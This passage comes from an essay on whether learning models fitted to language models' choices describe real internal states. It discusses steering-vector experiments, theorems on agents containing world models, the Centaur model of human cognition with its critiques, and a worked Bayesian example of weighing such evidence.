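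This is a successful prediction about an intervention, which most studies of fitted parameters lack. If steering had increased the weight the network gave to each example, it would have changed $\gamma$, and the curves would have had different shapes at different steering strengths. Instead, one set of constants fitted all the curves. The vector also did more than make the word "Yes" more likely, since "No" was the matching answer for half of the statements.

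It is less clear that the vector changes a prior inside the network. The equation adds its terms, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. A network could weigh the examples first and then have the vector add a constant to the result, with the same effect on its answers. "Prior" accurately describes the constant's role in the equation, but the experiment doesn't show that the network has a separate starting belief.

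The high correlation has limits. The observed probabilities were averages over 100 random sets of examples, and the researchers say that their model fits such averages better than it fits the raw data. Many of the held-out steering strengths would also have fallen between strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. Very strong steering broke the pattern and brought the answers back towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

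One language model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the belief non-linearly, their method may have produced a poor vector, or the model may not represent the concept at all. Failure to steer a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the quantity.

### Steering a preference for risk

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) took the opposite approach, using behaviour to build the steering vector. They asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between two gambles that could each pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random new one, until Gemma had made 3,000 choices. If Gemma picks one gamble over another two-thirds of the time, the method treats the first as twice as preferred. After many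 rounds, the gambles kept most often indicate what Gemma prefers.

The researchers next asked Gemma how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and fitted a regression to predict the preferences from those activations. The regression was in effect a probe, and they used its coefficients as the vector to steer the network.

Adding the vector made Gemma more willing to take risks, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. The test choices included one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A second vector, which came from asking Gemma how much it would pay for each gamble, also shifted its choices. A third, made by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect on them.

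Some of the effects carried over to quite different tasks. Vectors from the gambling choices changed how risky Gemma rated 150 everyday activities and how it completed sentences about them. With positive steering, for example, it called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other kinds of theft. But the results were uneven, and with positive steering Gemma still called cheating on an exam "a very bad idea".

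The evidence of transfer also comes from different layers. Zhu and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each layer and chose the layer that worked best in each numerical test. For the vectors from the gambling choices, this was layer 39 for choices between gambles and layer 8 for risk ratings. The researchers compare this order to perception coming before decision in people. Because they changed different activations in the two tests, the results don't show that one internal preference controls both.

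Their two behavioural vectors raise a similar doubt. Both came from preferences over the same gambles, and both steered choices, but the correlation between them was −0.63 in layer 1, close to zero in layer 10 and only 0.64 in layer 41. If each vector were simply Gemma's preference for risk, the correlation should have been much higher.

The study also did not change a parameter of a standard economic model. The researchers measured preferences without assuming an equation, and found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched the overall pattern. An economist could still calculate a risk-aversion parameter for Gemma before and after steering, but the theory behind that parameter doesn't describe Gemma's choices well.

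### When a vector moves a choice

A vector thought to represent a quantity in a cognitive model may change a network's choices by changing that quantity or in some other way. Suppose a researcher adds a vector thought to represent the value of A to the network in the slot-machine example, and the chance of choosing A rises from 64% to 83%. In the fitted model, the same rise would result from increasing A's value by 0.2, adding a fixed preference for the letter A worth 1 on the log-odds scale, or raising the inverse temperature from 5 to about 13.4.

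The explanations differ once the researcher applies the same change in a second situation, or looks at what happens after A pays out.

| What the vector changes | Chance of A when its value is 0.6185 | Chance of A when its value is 0.1715 | Prediction error if A, first valued at 0.6185, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 16% | 0.38 |
| Value of A | 83% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Preference for the letter A | 83% | 34% | 0.38 |
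| Inverse temperature | 83% | 1% | 0.38 |

Testing on a losing machine is enough to rule out a change in the inverse temperature, but not to distinguish a higher value for the machine from a preference for its letter. To distinguish these, the researcher could swap the two machines' letters. A preference for the letter A would then make the network favor the other machine, while a higher value would still make it favor the original one. The prediction error also separates the two explanations, because a win produces a smaller error if the network already values the machine highly. If researchers had found a feature that tracks prediction errors, as Demircan and colleagues did, they could check whether its activation shrinks by the right amount when A wins.

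The strength of the push matters too. Zhu and colleagues multiplied their vectors by up to 900, and Bigelow and colleagues saw behaviour break down at high strengths. A large enough push may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and a change in its choices there is weak evidence of how it normally makes them. Copying activations from another run avoids much of this problem, because the network produced those activations in response to a real prompt.

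## What evidence should change a researcher's reading

Most researchers who fit a learning model to a language model's choices never run a swap inside the network, so their reading depends heavily on whether they first presume an as-if or a realist one. There are arguments for either presumption.

### Why start with an as-if reading

Training rewards a language model's output, not its method, so a match in behaviour is little evidence about which method the network learned. Block makes a similar argument about selection in evolution.

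*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also picks up Isaac Newton's mechanics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation later explained those shapes and also solved problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

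They then trained the network a little further, to report the gravitational force on a planet. If it already organised orbits by mass and distance, a few examples should have been enough. But after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula is

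$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities arrived at Newton's law every time.

The comparison learner had an advantage because it was given the planets' masses. A record of positions contains little information about a planet's mass, since a light planet and a heavy one on the same orbit follow almost the same path. But missing masses would not explain why three of the network's five formulas leave out distance.

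Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had kept enough information about the board to continue the game.

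These results are evidence against only some hypotheses about what the networks represent. The orbit network might still represent the shape of each ellipse, for instance. The test also measures what a network learns easily from a few more examples, so a network could fail it even if it represented the masses and distances in a form that the further training did not use.

### Why start with a realist reading

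Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. They assume that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any situation to any other.

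The proof recovers these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must bet either that the door will open at most $k$ times in ten pulls or that it will open more than $k$ times, and then make the pulls. When $k$ is 2, "more than" is the better bet, with a 62% chance of being right. When $k$ is 3, "at most" is better, with a 65% chance. A competent agent therefore changes its bet when $k$ goes from 2 to 3, and an observer can infer from this that the door opens about three times in ten.

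Longer goals allow finer estimates. Let $P$ be the true probability, $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, $n$ the largest number of steps in a goal, and $\delta$ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P$ at 0.3 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on a trained agent in a small artificial environment. This version recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

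A second theorem matters more for slot machines. If an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, nobody can recover the probabilities of the outcomes from its behaviour. An agent that wants only the next reward has to choose the machine that pays more often, and it makes the same choice whether the chances are 80% and 20% or 31% and 30%. A bandit task is close to this case, although a player who tries a machine to learn about it is looking further ahead. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a value estimate in a language model that does well at slot machines.

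### What "contain" means

The theorem supports a stronger claim than that an agent behaves as if it had a world model. Economists use representation theorems to assign an agent beliefs and utilities that would make its choices rational, and Richens and colleagues point out that one might assign these even to an agent that acts at random. Their procedure recovers the true probabilities of the environment, which could not be recovered from a random agent's behaviour.

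But the theorem does not establish the state claim, that some internal state corresponds to the probability and affects what the agent does. It holds for any architecture, including an imaginary table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Someone could work out the 0.3 by comparing entries in the table, although no entry contains that number and looking up an action does not involve it. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they have proved the existence of a world model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use". In their title, "contain" means that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour.

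*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to agents that act partly at random, do well only on average, and cannot see everything. The extension also shows that good performance forces an agent to make only the distinctions that matter to its tasks. Suppose an agent must choose between bets with success chances of 60% and 40%. If it takes the worse bet with probability $w$, it loses a fraction $w \times 0.2/0.6$ of the success it could have had. An agent that loses only 5% can therefore take the worse bet at most 15% of the time. But if the chances are 51% and 49%, it can take the worse bet every time and lose less than 4%.

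Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a related conclusion for agents that see only part of their environment, if researchers can return them to an earlier point and try again. This is easy with a language model, because a researcher can send the same prompt twice.

Nayebi's point also removes most of the apparent conflict with the orbit experiment, because the orbit network had to predict positions and nothing in its training required it to calculate a force. A researcher who fits a learning model to a language model can usefully ask whether the language model would have done worse in training without the quantity that the learning model includes. Running value estimates are only one way to play slot machines well, so it seems reasonable to start somewhat sceptical of the state claim and let evidence change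 that.

### The case for Centaur

The most heavily contested inference from matched behaviour to matched process is about people. In this case, a language model replaces the equations as the model of human participants. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

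Each model's score is its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A score of 0.44 means a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person actually made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar two-stage choice task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
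| Three slot machines, after training that included two-machine tasks but none with three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. In the task with three machines, the cognitive model did little better than guessing. The researchers had taken its parameters from a similar two-machine task, so this is another case of fitted parameters that did not transfer.

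Binz and colleagues also let Centaur generate whole sessions by itself. When choosing between two machines, it earned about as much as people and showed a similar preference for the less familiar machine. In a game of predicting other players, it was right about people 64% of the time but about an artificial player only 35% of the time. Human participants had also found people easier to predict. Centaur's internal activations predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. They conclude that the next step is to turn Centaur into "a unified theory of human cognition".

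### Altered instructions

Critics objected to that step more than to the predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from theories of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the published version of the Centaur paper tempered an earlier claim to be the first true unified model. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) welcomes the collection of experiments but not the theoretical claim. According to a news article in Science (2025), critics complained that Centaur can recall far too many digits. This is a good kind of objection because a system that shared people's memory processes should share their limits.

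Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the information in its prompts. They altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. The first version removed the instructions, and the second removed everything except the past choices. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the prompt contained. A system that followed this order would no longer choose as people did.

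Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones. It beat them on two tasks when given only past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice. They add that it remained sensitive to context, since every alteration made its predictions worse.

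The misleading instruction to always press J is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt still listed the choices of a real participant, who had never seen the instruction and had not always pressed J. Centaur is meant to predict that participant's choices, and a good predictor would give little weight to an instruction the participant was plainly not following. The version of the prompt with only past choices is harder to dismiss, because in two tasks Centaur still predicted better than the models the field regarded as its best.

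Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They trained fourteen smaller language models on the same transcripts and altered the prompts for eight of them in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score with the altered prompt}}{\ln k - \text{score with the full prompt}}$$

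Here $k$ is the number of options. In a task with two options and a full-prompt score of 0.44, an $R$ of 0.84 means that the score worsens to 0.48 and the typical probability of the actual choice falls from 64% to 62%.

| What the prompt still contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual sentences, with vague words such as "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
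| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm to the predictions, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the content of the trials pushed them below chance. The language models had not been trained on such vague sentences, and the odd wording may account for part of the drop. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that past choices are enough in general.

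Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but it did affect them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. Both results fit the tasks, because trial order matters only in the second.

Oh and Gobet defend these language models against the charge of using shortcuts, but they do not claim that the models work like people. They write that the models "commit to no architecture and no mechanism", and propose using them to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that theorists can see how much their own models leave unexplained. This seems right, because a system must use the same information as people to choose the way they do, but it could also use that information in a different way.

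Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) further weaken the argument from fit in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output by a theory of human competence just because the output matches people's. Centaur's training rewarded agreement with people, so that agreement is unsurprising. The researchers also gave other language models a description of the two-stage choice task without training them on it. Some of these fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and such models also came close to it in predicting brain scans. The comparison shows that the match didn't require Centaur's special training. It doesn't show that Centaur's process differs from people's, because the other language models may choose in much the same way as Centaur.

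Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, describe the same gap in older terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn counted them as strongly equivalent only if they also run the same algorithm using the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues judge Centaur to be at most weakly equivalent to people.

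### Observations that could separate the readings

Overall fit is unlikely to settle a dispute between as-if and realist readings. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a language model can match people well on average and still fail on the one comparison an experiment was meant to make. They recommend looking for results that rival explanations predict differently.

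The table shows roughly how the as-if and realist readings differ for a learning model fitted to a language model. An as-if reading alone implies nothing about the network's internals, so its column lists what to expect if the network produces its choices by some method other than the one the learning model describes.

| Observation | As-if reading | Realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit | Expected, since many methods give similar choices | Expected |
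| Transfer to new tasks | Only where the other method happens to give similar choices again | Expected wherever the network learns in the same way |
| Characteristic errors | The errors of the other method, such as sticking to a letter | The errors that the learning rule would make |
| Changed rewards | The old parameters may stop predicting | Choices change at the pace set by the learning rate, unless the network adjusts the rate |
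| Swapped internal values | No change, or a change the model does not predict | The choice probabilities change by the predicted amount |

Errors are useful evidence because a good method and a bad one may produce the same choices when the choice is easy. Suppose machine A has won 40 of 50 plays and then loses three times in a row, while machine B is worth 0.5. A learner with a learning rate of 0.3 whose value for A had settled at 0.8 would lower it to 0.8 × 0.7³, or 0.27. With an inverse temperature of 5, it would choose A only 24% of the time. A learner that counts wins would still value A at 40/53, or 0.75, and with the same inverse temperature would choose it 78% of the time. Leaving a good machine after a short unlucky streak is a mistake typical of the first learner.

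A researcher cannot use errors to tell a step-by-step learner from one that calculates the same weighted sum from the whole list. Telling them apart still requires a swap followed by a new outcome.

Each row bears more on some claims than on others. If the fitted learning rate is 0.3 in a casino story and 0.6 in a story about planets, the disposition claim fails, even if a swap worked well in the casino story, but a claim about the algorithm could still be true. If the rate stayed at 0.3 across a hundred stories, that would be excellent evidence for the disposition but would not settle which algorithm the model uses.

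### An invented example of updating

Bayes' rule can combine such observations. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher is assessing the claim that a certain language model carries an estimate of each slot machine's value and uses these estimates to choose between machines. The researcher is mildly sceptical and starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. For each observation, the researcher multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

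| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds after it | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Good fit | 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.22 |
| Transfer to a new task | 3 | 0.825 | 0.45 |
| Then a successful swap | 8 | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| Or a failed swap | 0.2 | 0.165 | 0.14 |

The good fit should barely change the researcher's reading, because it is nearly as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A successful swap would have a likelihood ratio of 8 if swaps succeed 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A failed swap would then have probabilities of 20% and 90%, a ratio of about 0.2, and would leave the researcher more sceptical than at the start.

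A failed swap is weaker evidence against the claim if swaps often fail for technical reasons, such as a badly chosen layer. If swaps succeed only 40% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is still 8 for a success but 0.63 for a failure. The probability of the claim after a failure would then be 0.34 instead of 0.14.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. Suppose the language model tends to repeat its choices, and this tendency produced both the good fit and the transfer. Once the researcher has seen the fit, the transfer is less surprising, so its ratio might be 1.2 instead of 3. This lowers the final probability after a successful swap from 0.87 to 0.73. Similarly, repeating the swap on similar prompts, with the same mapping from activations to values, would not justify another factor of 8. Applying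 that factor again would raise the probability from 0.87 to 0.98, even though the two swaps are nearly the same observation.

A researcher's starting odds also still matter. After the same three favourable results, a researcher who began at even odds would reach a probability of 0.96, while one who began at odds of 1 to 19 would reach only 0.58.

### How much evidence a purpose requires

Someone who wants to forecast a language model's next choices in a familiar task can ignore most of this evidence. The forecasts depend on the pattern in the choices, so they are equally good whether the probability of the state claim is 0.14 or 0.87. The forecaster needs a test on new runs of the same task.

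Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the favourable ratings and follow the best expert only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule got wrong, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A new rule that blended the two considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. This procedure works if Centaur predicts accurately, whether or not it thinks like a person.

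Forecasting new kinds of task requires more evidence. When Oh and Gobet tested their fourteen language models on people from the experiments in the training data, all fourteen beat the best language model without such training, but only three models did so on eighteen new experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore trust their models to measure predictability within the training tasks and regard them as unvalidated elsewhere.

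Predicting behaviour after retraining is even harder, because retraining changes the weights that produced the old pattern. The Lucas critique applies, with the developer in the government's place. Knowing that a network contains value estimates would help, but retraining might preserve the estimates and change how quickly the network corrects them, or stop them from affecting its behaviour. The researcher needs evidence about which parts of the process stay the same.

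Small trial runs can provide some of that evidence. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks on small sets of made-up examples and measured whether the networks treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. Networks that did better on this test also learned new tasks about the board better. A researcher could likewise retrain copies of a language model on a few examples and see which fitted parameters change. That requires access to the weights or the developer's permission to retrain the model. Without either, outside researchers have to refit their cognitive models after each release.
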